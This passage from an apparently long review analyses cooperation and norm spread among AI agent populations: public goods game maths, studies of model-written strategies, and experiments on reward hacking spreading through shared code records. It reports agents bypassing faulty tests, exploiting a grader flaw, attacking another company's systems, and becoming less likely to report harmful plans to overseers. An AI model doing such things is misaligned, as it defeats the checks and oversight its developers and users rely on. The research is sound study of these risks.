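| 20 | 2% | 6% | 29% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4% |

After ten rounds, the population that started at 95 percent still looks cooperative, but it is heading for the same place as the others.

### When contributors meet each other

Contributors can do better than free-riders on average if they tend to share groups with other contributors. Assortment, a, measures this tendency as the probability that a given partner of a contributor is also a contributor, minus the probability that a given partner of a free-rider is a contributor. It is 0 if agents meet at random in a large population and 1 if contributors meet only other contributors.

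Let each agent either give one unit or keep it, and let x be the share of contributors in the population. A contributor's partners each give with probability a + (1 − a) × x, and a free-rider's partners each give with probability (1 − a) × x. With multiplier r and groups of N, the average payoffs are

contributor: (r/N) × [1 + (N − 1) × (a + (1 − a) × x)]

free-rider: 1 + (r/N) × (N − 1) × (1 − a) × x.

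Subtracting the second from the first removes x, and contributors earn more only if

(r/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × a) > 1.

When the pool doubles, groups of 4 need an assortment above 1/3, and groups of 64 need about 0.49. Random matching gives neither.

Because x drops out, unconditional contributors either gain at every share or lose at every share, so there is no tipping point and an early majority has no special advantage. The formula also covers the case where the whole population is one group. A contributor then has one fewer contributor among its partners than a free-rider has, so a is −1/(N − 1), the left side is zero, and a contributor earns exactly one unit less than a free-rider.

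Networks can produce assortment, because agents that copy their neighbours come to resemble them. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* placed 50 copies of GPT-4o on networks, where they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and let their prompts spread and mutate for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted on every type of network tested, but its stability depended heavily on the network's structure. A shared service in which any assistant may compete with any other has no such structure.

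### Conditional strategies and random matching

Agents who meet at random can still direct their giving towards groups that give back. For example, in a 20-round game played in groups of four, each player gives or keeps one unit per round, and the pool doubles. Players are either free-riders, who never give, or conditional cooperators, who give in the first round and afterwards only if at least k of their three partners gave in the previous round.

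If k is 3, one free-rider is enough to end cooperation after the first round. The free-rider earns 2.5 in that round and 1 in each of the other 19, or 21.5 in total. That is more than its groupmates, who earn 20.5 each, but much less than the 40 that each member earns in a group of four conditional cooperators. Users who compare earnings across the population would therefore copy the conditional cooperators.

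Whether such cooperators spread depends on how many there already are. On average, a conditional cooperator with k = 3 earns 19x³ − 0.5 more than a free-rider, where x is the share of conditional cooperators. The 0.5 is the net cost of giving in the first round, and x³ is the chance that all three partners are also conditional cooperators. Conditional cooperators therefore earn more than free-riders when x is above about 30 percent.

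| Partners who must have given | What happens under payoff-based imitation |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | Conditional cooperators decline from any share |
| At least 2 of 3 | Above about 15%, they move towards a stable 72% |
| All 3 | Above about 30%, they take over |

The first rule is too lenient because three players who follow it keep giving alongside a free-rider. The free-rider earns 50, while each member of an all-cooperator group earns 40. The strictest rule creates a tipping point, so an early majority could lead this population to lasting cooperation.

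In groups of 64, the threshold for the strictest rule rises to about 95 percent, because all 63 partners must be conditional cooperators. A more lenient rule that allows 15 free-riders among the 63 partners is not advantageous at any share of conditional cooperators. Free-riders do well in groups that meet this rule, and a single player's choice rarely decides whether a group meets it.

### Strategies written as code

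Willis and colleagues tested payoff-based imitation with strategies written by language models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models that have since been overtaken, to describe a strategy in plain language and then turn it into Python code. Half of the prompts asked for a collective, altruistic, benevolent or prosocial strategy, and the other half asked for a selfish, self-interested, individualistic or opportunistic one. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies of each kind, which the paper labels Collective and Selfish.

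Writing a strategy as code lets people read it before using it, and lets hundreds of agents play without calling a language model every round. The strategy also stays the same from game to game, although it can respond to what happens within a game. The public goods game lasted 20 rounds. In each round, every player gave or kept one unit, the pool doubled, and players learned only how many others had given.

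Willis and colleagues ran each strategy against all 5,461 possible sequences of partners' choices in a four-player, seven-round game. Claude's Collective strategies gave 68 percent of the time, GPT's 67 percent and Gemini's 39 percent, while the Selfish strategies gave between 8 and 14 percent. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies were on average closest to the rule "give if at least one partner gave", while Gemini's were closest to "give if all three did". By the calculation above, pure versions of the first rule would lose to free-riders under random matching, but pure versions of the second could survive against them.

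The researchers then mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4 to 256. For Claude and GPT, welfare in the public goods game collapsed when only around 40 percent of the group had the Collective prompt. GPT groups with a Selfish majority came close to the lowest possible welfare. Gemini groups did reasonably well even when every member was Selfish, largely because those strategies were much more likely to give in the first round.

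The collapse depends on who is in the group at the start, so it could come from a tipping point or just from having fewer members who give. The published code makes it possible to check which explanation is right for one pair of strategies.

### A tipping point in GPT's code

The paper includes the most typical strategy of each kind. GPT's Collective strategy contributes in the first round, then contributes whenever at least half of the group, itself included, did so in the previous round. Its Selfish strategy keeps its unit in the first two rounds and in the last. In between, it contributes once at least half of its partners have done so for two rounds in a row, as long as their contributions aren't falling. If fewer than half of its partners contribute for two rounds in a row, it defects permanently.

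In a group of 64 with only these two strategies and 32 Collective members, exactly half give at first. The Selfish members join in the third round, and everyone then gives until the last round, so players give in 92.5 percent of all choices. With one fewer Collective member, the group misses the halfway mark in the first round and nobody gives again, so players give in 2.4 percent of choices.

The pattern can also outlast the members who started it, which makes it true lock-in, at least until the game ends. Suppose a group begins with 40 Collective and 24 Selfish members, and an experimenter replaces all 40 Collective members with copies of the Selfish strategy after the fifth round. The copies inherit the record of earlier rounds. All 64 members are now Selfish, but each reads a history of partners giving and keeps giving until the last round. The same 64 strategies would never give if they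 started a new game without that history.

Payoff-based imitation undermines cooperation between games, even when cooperation is going well. In the group of 40 Collective and 24 Selfish members, the Selfish members give in three fewer rounds, so each earns 40.75 while each Collective member earns 37.75. If every user in the group then copies the higher earners and the next game starts with a blank record, everyone earns 20, because no Collective members are left to get cooperation started.

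Claude's typical Collective strategy has no such tipping point when it plays copies of itself. It always gives if at least half of its partners gave, and it still gives 25 percent of the time when almost all of them defected. In a large group that starts badly, those few contributions lead to more, and everyone is giving within about four rounds. The same leniency exposes the group to free-riders.

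These are single strategies, but the real sets were varied. The averages for those sets collapse near 40 percent, but this doesn't show that every group had a threshold there.

### Imitation among 512 users

To study how the mix of strategies would change, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two kinds of prompt. In every generation, the simulation put their agents into random groups until each had played four games. Each user then looked at a random other user and adopted that user's model and prompt with probability

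1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other user earned, scaled so that the largest possible gap is 1. The parameter β sets how closely users follow earnings, and it was 1 in the main runs. Users saw which model and prompt others had but not the code, so a user who switched drew a new strategy from the matching set. Rare random changes kept every option in play. The results below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

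| Game | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: Collective prompts | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Welfare in the public goods game equals the share of choices in which agents gave, because it runs from 0 when nobody gives to 100 percent when everyone does. Agents in groups of four therefore gave in 65 percent of their choices, although only 40 percent of the agents had the Collective prompt. In groups of 64, agents almost never gave, and 65 percent of users ended up with GPT's Selfish strategies.

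The welfare figures for the other games have different zero points. In the collective-risk game, where half of the group had to contribute, a group scores zero when it falls one contributor short, which is the worst outcome. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes would score 24 percent on this scale, so the 23 percent that large groups reached is not evidence of partial success.

### Why small groups did better

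Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Random groups of four sometimes contain only agents with the Collective prompt, and these agents earn more than agents in other groups. If 40 percent of users have the Collective prompt, about 2.6 percent of random groups of four consist entirely of such agents, but almost no random groups of 64 do.

Lucky groups cannot make unconditional contributors succeed on average, because the assortment formula already counts those groups. Luck might matter if users judged a set-up on only a few games. But when Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which evens out luck, the Collective share stayed at 40 percent and welfare fell only from 65 to 63 percent. Conditional strategies are a better explanation, because they raise a cooperative agent's average earnings by continuing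 to give in good groups and withdrawing from bad ones. Small groups contain fewer partners who can spoil this.

The required assortment also depends on the multiplier. Willis and colleagues doubled the pool at both sizes, so each contribution returned 0.5 units to every player in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. If it had also returned 0.5 in the larger group, the required assortment would have been below 0.02. Large groups are therefore at a disadvantage mainly when members have to divide a fixed benefit, such as capacity on a rate-limited service, where an assistant that holds back frees room for a limited number of other requests. However, an answer that everyone can reuse doesn't become less valuable to one assistant when more assistants read it.

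Cooperation in the small groups also depended on how closely users followed earnings.

| β | Chance of copying at the largest possible gap | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 4: Collective | Groups of 64: welfare | Groups of 64: Collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 71% | 53% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 98% | 49% | 18% | 1% | 4% |

The 65 percent for groups of four depends on how closely users watch performance, and closer watching leads to less cooperation at both group sizes. Willis and colleagues leave out real users' switching costs and loyalties to particular products, which would slow the decline.

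In the common-resource game, strong selection raised welfare instead. Agents took either a small or a large harvest from a stock that regrew but that overuse could destroy. In groups of four, raising β from 1 to 4 cut the Collective share from 56 to 12 percent, but welfare rose from 91 to 94 percent. Gemini's Selfish strategies then made up 87 percent of the population, and in small groups they managed the stock well. A prompt for selfish strategies can thus produce restraint if the model accounts for the harm that overuse would do to its own user.

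The damage from one agent's overharvesting is less visible in a larger group. Suppose that, under the paper's regrowth rule, one agent takes the large harvest in all 20 rounds while its partners always take the small one. In a group of 4, it runs the stock down by more than half and earns about 15 percent more than it would have through restraint. In a group of 64, the stock hardly changes and it earns 97 percent more. An assistant on a service with thousands of users is much closer to the group of 64.

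Games between two players are a poor guide to these larger groups. In a pair, withholding cooperation hurts only the partner who defected, but in a public goods game it also hurts everyone who gave. Cooperation in two-player games would therefore not contradict the collapse in groups of 64. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, an earlier study by part of the same team, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let written strategies compete in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that different models' biases favoured either aggressive or cooperative strategies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) later studied selection among strategies in the same game, using newer models from several providers.

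### Strategies handed down between generations

Users who copy a successful set-up may also rewrite it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with models that are now several generations old. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent, the donor, gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Partners never met again, but the donor could see how its partner had treated another agent when it was last the donor, and how that other agent had behaved before. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

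Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents generally became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups showed no clear trend. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model only five times, and the results for Claude and Gemini varied considerably between runs, while GPT-4o's donations fell in all five. In each model's best run, donations rose by 4.35 percent per generation for Claude and 1.23 percent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 percent for GPT-4o.

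The variation between runs could mean that the strategies in the first generation determine where a group ends up. Claude's agents did start out more generous than the other models' agents. But nobody assigned the opening strategies, and small random differences can add up over ten generations even without a tipping point. A stronger test would be to start many populations from the same strategies and check whether they reach similar outcomes.

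It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that newcomers might write more generous strategies than the ones they had read, regardless of who survived. Donations would then rise even if generosity had not helped agents survive. In Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in only six generations, about as many as expected by chance, though the size of the differences also matters. The market study therefore adds a neutral condition without selection. It also does not tell its agents the rules of the market, whereas Vallinder and Hughes told theirs that the best-performing half would survive, which may have encouraged them to plan for it.

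### Learning from reward

Training an agent on reward is called reinforcement learning. A very simple learner gives one unit with probability p and keeps it otherwise. After each round, it becomes more likely to repeat its choice if its payoff was higher than usual, and less likely if it was lower. In any one round, its partners' choices may affect its payoff more than its own choice does. Over many rounds, the effects of its partners' choices average out, leaving the net gain from giving.

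In the linear game this gain is m − 1 per unit, which is negative whatever the partners do, so p falls towards zero from any starting point. The fall can be extremely slow, because a learner that gives 99 percent of the time rarely tries the alternative and so gets little evidence about it. Under the basic policy-gradient method, which adjusts the odds of each choice in proportion to its effect on reward, p changes about 640 times more slowly at 99 percent than at 50 percent. A model that starts generous may therefore stay generous throughout a training run even though it has not reached a stable outcome.

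A repeated game can have two stable outcomes. Suppose the learner chooses, at the start of each game, between always keeping its units and giving as long as every partner gave in the round before. If each partner chooses the conditional strategy with probability p, and the game lasts T rounds, the gain from choosing it is

(T − 1) × (r − 1) × p^(N − 1) − (1 − r/N).

The first term is what the group gains in the remaining rounds, multiplied by the chance that all the partners are willing. The second is what a learner loses by giving in the first round. Learners drift towards giving when p is above a certain value, and towards never giving when it is below. With a doubled pool, the tipping points are as follows.

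| Rounds per game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 5 | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 30% | 95% |
| 100 | 17% | 93% |

The learners' starting policies determine the outcome in this model. With the same payoffs, four learners in a 20-round game learn to cooperate if each begins with a 40 percent chance of cooperating conditionally, but learn to free-ride if each begins with a 20 percent chance. In groups of 64, nearly every learner would have to start out as a conditional cooperator for the group to learn to cooperate.

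Learning also requires experimentation, which players with a strict strategy don't tolerate. If each player departs from its strategy in 2 percent of rounds, a group of four conditional cooperators plays an average of about 13 rounds up to and including the first departure, while a group of 64 plays 1.4. Longer games therefore help the larger group much less than the table suggests, unless the learners learn to forgive mistakes, but forgiveness lets free-riders take advantage of the group.

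Trained models can reach different outcomes under the same payoffs, but the experiments that show this varied something other than the starting policy. Weis and colleagues, for example, varied the mix of training partners. No one has yet trained language models in a large public goods game from different initial shares of conditional cooperators, so the tipping points in the table are predictions for such an experiment.

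### Rewarding the group

A developer can also change what the score measures. Suppose an agent's reward is its own payoff plus a fraction w of each partner's payoff. Giving one unit costs it 1, returns m to it, and adds m to each of the N − 1 partners. Training therefore favours giving if

(r/N) × (1 + (N − 1) × w) > 1.

This is the assortment formula with w in place of a. If contributions to the pool are doubled, an agent in a group of 64 must value each partner's payoff at about half of its own for giving to be worthwhile. When every agent receives the group's total as its reward, w is 1, and giving increases that reward whenever the multiplier is above 1.

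The choice of score matters when optimising prompts as well as weights. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used automatic search to improve the prompts of a Qwen model. With the original prompts, groups never succeeded in a threshold public goods game or in managing a common resource. When the search optimised the group's welfare, they succeeded most of the time. But across the games tested, more cooperation did not always raise success or welfare, because some games require the right number of contributors or good timing.

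A shared reward is harder to learn from than an individual one, because an agent that did nothing useful gets the same score as the one that solved the problem. If nine agents each contribute half the time, independently of one another, each agent's choice accounts for only a ninth of the variation in the group's total. Some developers avoid this difficulty by training only the agent that coordinates the others.

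In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained all the agents in a group together. A chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists, and all of them ran on one model with 120 billion parameters. The agents worked on tasks in 147 environments, sharing files and a message board. Every action by every agent received credit based on the same collective result. This improved the group's work without any estimate of each agent's contribution.

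But training on a collective reward did not steadily make the model more cooperative. In collective-action experiments, Zarov and colleagues found that its cooperation varied with enforcement and with the incentives in each situation. Cooperation learned from rewards for joint success on shared tasks may not carry over to situations in which members can gain at the group's expense. These results come from one model, so they do not show whether another training run would follow the same path.

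Zarov and colleagues found that agents trained on a group's reward almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, at every stage of training. But the agents became less likely to report others' harmful plans to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, one about agents taking control and the other about a cyberattack. The researchers suggest this happened because nothing in training had rewarded reporting to people outside the organisation, but they did not test this explanation.

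## How rule-breaking spreads through shared records

Agents that work together on real tasks mostly see one another's behaviour through what they leave behind, such as code, notes and messages. If early behaviour sets a group's norm, the first entries in a shared record should affect what later agents do. The best evidence for this concerns reward hacking, which means earning a passing score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

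Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the fault, while a cheating agent submitted code that passed the faulty test. In most team experiments, agents could open a file with each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed and "rejected" if it failed.

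### One accepted violation

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Only the teams had been told that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see, and Vaid found that this one sentence caused the gap. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

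Once the record contained teammates' work, 94 percent of agents who could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who could see only honest work. Even so, honest teams may not stay honest. If each member of an honest team of four has an independent 4 percent chance of cheating in any round, there is about an 80 percent chance that somebody cheats within ten rounds. In a team of 16, somebody is likely to cheat within two rounds. The cheat then appears in everyone's record. Vaid's teams played only three rounds, too few to show this. Some teams may also have stayed honest because they had problems on which agents rarely cheat.

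Vaid avoided that difficulty in another experiment by choosing how many accepted cheats the record contained.

| Model | Cheated with no cheats in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase in cheating comes with the first cheat. In a team of 16, one cheat is about 6 percent of the entries. If GPT-4.1 responds to that one cheat as it does in the table, 86 percent of the team would cheat in the next round. The response curve would then start above the diagonal, so there would be no tipping point below which honesty recovers, and an early majority of honest agents would not stop cheating from spreading.

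Two other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more when they saw an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Which model the team used therefore mattered more than how most of its members behaved at the start.

### Approval and method

Other agents learn from an accepted cheat both that the system tolerates cheating and how to cheat successfully. Vaid partly separated these two effects by showing agents the same code with different verdicts. Among Luna agents, 96 percent cheated when the record marked a cheat as accepted, compared with 68 percent when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Since the method was the same, the verdict accounts for the 28-point difference. Agents could also run the visible tests themselves, so they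 did not need a label to find out whether code passed. But the extra line mentioned a penalty, so the agents that held back may have been avoiding punishment rather than following a norm.

The 68 percent who cheated anyway fit the other explanation, that they found a method in the record when every honest attempt had failed. Most agents also copied a cheat even when the record had marked it as rejected from the start. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer assigned the verdicts and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection, but the 34 percent has to be compared with the rate when no cheat was visible. For Luna, that rate ranged from 0 to 44 percent across the experiments, depending largely on the instructions.

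Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 95 to 81 percent for Luna, even though the record still showed the method and that it had been accepted. Some agents may have mistaken the faulty test for a real requirement, so part of the apparent cheating may have been confusion, as may part of the giving in public goods experiments. Good conduct is also hard to interpret. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a population may converge on high contributions through simple imitation, shared expectations or strategic giving, so the contributions alone do not prove that it has a norm.

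### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours but no verdicts. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the ordinary agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents with none.

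The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating directly, because it had only six neighbours, and the 11 percent who cheated early amount to about 21 of each network's 191 ordinary agents. Vaid noticed that some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and tested whether large teams or seeing honest teammates fail could explain this. Large teams made almost no difference, but seeing failures increased cheating. With an empty record, nobody in a small team cheated, while 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

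Cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater in each network. The published counts imply that eight networks had the first problem and four had the second. Each agent worked on only one problem, so the experiment didn't test whether a norm carries over to a new task. Cheating was still rising when the experiment ended, with the planted cheater still present, so we can't tell where it would have settled or whether it would have lasted.

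### Silent and outspoken honest agents

The planted honest agents made up a quarter of each network, about the share that overturned a convention in Centola's naming game. Cheating still spread when they stayed silent, and their failures may have encouraged it. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12 percent of ordinary agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30 percent.

Warnings had an even larger effect in small teams. With one cheater among six teammates and no verdicts in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But warnings were much less effective when the record marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82 percent of agents cheated after the same warning, compared with 20 percent when the record contained no verdict. A message from the cheater endorsing its own approach made no difference, perhaps because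 teammates could already see everything they needed in its code.

Honesty could hardly spread by example in these experiments, because an honest submission looked like a failure. A good example may have more influence where agents can see that compliance works. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), models acted as purchasing assistants under a rule that required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. When violations carried a small fine, four models complied more after hearing about a peer that had complied, and less after hearing about one that had escaped a penalty.

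Harmless ideas can also spread more easily than harmful ones. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted an agent with a cause to promote in a team of six coding agents. Concern for whales spread in every kind of model they tested with it, while a doctrine of AI supremacy spread only in some. A brief warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune. However, the researchers had refined the messages over many generations to make them spread, and an agent gives up much less by writing about whales than by accepting a failed test.

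### A hundred agents with a shared library

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described cheating that arose among AI agents without a planted cheater. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them to collaborate and not to cheat. The platform copied every accepted proof into a library that all the agents could read. The agents genuinely solved 37 problems in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, others learned of it from the library, and within half an hour the grader had accepted answers to all 34 remaining problems.

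| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Exploited the flaw | 9% |
| Refused at first, then exploited it | 5% |
| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Cheating began after an hour of honest work, but it never became the usual behaviour. Fourteen agents were enough to use up the problems, because each problem closed to everyone else after the first accepted answer. This rule also makes it hard to say why five agents changed their minds. One reasoned that the ban must be a bluff, since its peers had cheated without consequences. Another saw the problems disappearing and decided to cheat faster, but it may just have been responding to competition.

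The objectors outnumbered the cheats. They audited the library, warned other agents, called for a boycott and sent complaints to a feedback channel that nobody monitored during the run. They found evidence against the method in the same library that had spread it, but they had no way to stop anyone. In a separate incident in 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during testing and cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found no evidence that any of them had tried to report the attack.

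### After the first cheater leaves

The experiments with planted contributors left open what happens after the planted agents leave. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this for cheating in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small models until they cheated on coding tasks, then gave their accepted code to other models as examples. In longer chains, each agent read only accepted code from the agent before it, so the original cheater directly influenced only the next agent.

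Their mathematical model shows when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose each agent reads k accepted submissions, of which a small share x are cheats. The chance that one of the k is a cheat is about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that it solves a task honestly. For every u honest solutions, the next agents then produce about k × x × θ cheats, so

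next x ≈ (k × θ / u) × x.

The cheat spreads if k × θ / u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying, and u is the share of tasks agents can solve honestly. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, the ratio is 0.56 when agents can honestly solve 90 percent of tasks and 2.5 when they can solve 20 percent. The formula holds only while cheats are rare. If agents copy much more readily after seeing several cheats, there could be a tipping point, where a cheat dies out if it starts out rare but takes hold if it starts out common.

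The experiments fit this account. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats along the chain. On tasks that a model could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased as the comments justifying it became more frequent and persuasive. This resembles lock-in, but the flawed check was still in place and determined which code the next agent saw. The cheating may have lasted because it kept passing the check, much as payoff-based imitation preserves whatever earns more.

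Models again differed greatly. When shown five examples from the cheater that others copied most, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74 percent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 percent. But GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in about a quarter of the cases where it had ten examples, failed its first attempt and could try again after reading the error report.

### Where a norm is stored

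Vaid's models had fixed weights, so teammates could influence them only through the text they read. To test how far this influence extended, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record.

| What the agent had when it began the second problem | Cheated, if the first record showed an accepted cheat | Cheated, if the first record was empty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole earlier conversation | 70% | 32% |
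| Only notes written by an earlier agent | 39% | 32% |

Cheating carried over strongly within a conversation, which still contained both the teammate's cheat and what the agent had done on the first problem. The 70 percent may therefore partly reflect agents staying consistent with their own conduct. With notes alone, the difference was 7 points, which could easily be chance with 168 agents in each condition. In the experiment with seeded public goods groups, agents with a short summary also carried little of their behaviour into a round with strangers.

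The second agent in the table was new and also had much less to read. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated the effects of these two differences on task knowledge. Agents played eight rounds of small text games with hidden rules. A series of new agents did as well as a single continuing agent if each received the complete record of earlier rounds. They did worse with 300-character notes, mainly because each note's writer had seen only the previous note and one round of play. If norms behave like task knowledge, a new agent that read the whole first conversation would cheat about as often as the agent it replaced, but Vaid did not test this.

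Memory can carry behaviour from one agent to another. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave twenty agents the accumulated memories of a single agent with an authoritarian character. On a set of personality measures, the recipients moved about 60 percent of the way towards the donor, slightly further than when they received its character description instead. The donor was extreme, so a milder habit might carry over less.

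The evidence so far suggests that these norms exist mainly in text and last as long as agents keep reading it. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where agents live for at most 100 steps and leave written objects behind, agents that could not see those objects passed norms on in conversation but could not preserve them. Keeping a record is not enough if agents don't reread it. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed a long-running group of agents, now numbering 27, that wrote guides and lists of lessons but rarely reread them.

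The norm preserved in a record can also differ from the original. In the same group, agents recorded a charity's polite rejection of a tool in their memory as an endorsement. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity used the tool for millions of beneficiaries. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar drift when they wiped agents' contexts between meetings, so that ideas could survive only in files. Some messages kept spreading after losing most of their original content.

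An operator can therefore remove such a norm by deleting the relevant entries and starting fresh conversations, provided no copies remain in other files. This would not work if developers had already trained a new model on the record. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would produce lasting misconduct.

### How this differs from a public goods game

In a public goods game, everyone already knows how to keep their money, so a player who sees others do it learns about their intentions but not a new method. Players can also always contribute, whereas honest agents in Vaid's experiments could never pass. In the formula for chains, u was zero, so every accepted entry was a cheat and no honest successes could dilute the effect. The agents also had no common pool, so one agent's cheating took nothing from the others. The 94 percent who cheated after an accepted cheat are therefore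 very weak evidence of how strongly agents would respond to a partner who stopped contributing. The 28-point effect of the verdict is more relevant, because the method stayed the same while the verdict changed.

The mathematics case was closer to a shared resource, because every false proof removed a problem that another agent might have solved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that was closer still, in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon flooded the queue with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

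This could have happened without any agent copying another. Anthropic attributes such failures to the similarity of agents that run on the same model. In its example, 18 out of 30 agents that started work at the same moment chose the same name for a branch of code. If most copies of a model overuse a service from the first minute, the early majority may reflect how that model behaves without influencing what happens next. An experimenter could test for this influence by showing some of the agents a log in which the others had held back.

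## Repetition, sanctions and agreements as causes of stable cooperation

A fine, a contract or a long partnership changes what a group member gains by contributing. If these incentives are strong enough, they may determine how much the group ends up cooperating, regardless of who contributed at the start. The best-known evidence comes from people who played the public goods game both with and without being able to punish each other.

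### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. They played in groups of four. Each member received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each groupmate had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

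In a one-off game, players who care only about money never pay to punish others, so such players should ignore the threat of punishment and give nothing. The table shows what the students gave.

| | No punishment: all rounds | No punishment: last round | Punishment: all rounds | Punishment: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

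Players mostly punished those who gave less than the others. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two-thirds of the round's earnings. In 89 percent of cases, a punished player in a fixed group who could have given more did so in the next round, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens. Punishment lowered earnings at first, because both the punisher and the punished player lost money. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two rounds.

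A group's history had little effect on how much it gave, whether it played with or without punishment first. Four fixed groups began with punishment and gave an average of 18.1 tokens in the tenth round. Their giving dropped as soon as punishment ended and was down to 3.6 ten rounds later. The other six began without punishment, fell to 3.0, and then rose to 18.3 once they could punish. In one of these six, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and all their tokens in the last round with it.

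Cooperation in these groups therefore lasted only as long as the rule did. Each rule change was also announced as a new experiment, and a restart alone can raise contributions for a while. But a restart cannot explain why contributions dropped when punishment ended, or why they then kept falling under one rule and rising under the other.

### How a fine changes the response curve

Suppose ten people who care only about money contribute to a pool that is tripled and shared equally, so that giving one unit costs the giver 0.7. Without fines, nobody gives, whatever the others do. If every member who gives also fines every member who doesn't by 0.2 units, someone who withholds loses 0.6 when three others give, which is still cheaper than giving, but 0.8 when four others give, which makes giving cheaper.

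| Who imposes the fines | What happens if members respond to the last round |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody gives, from any start |
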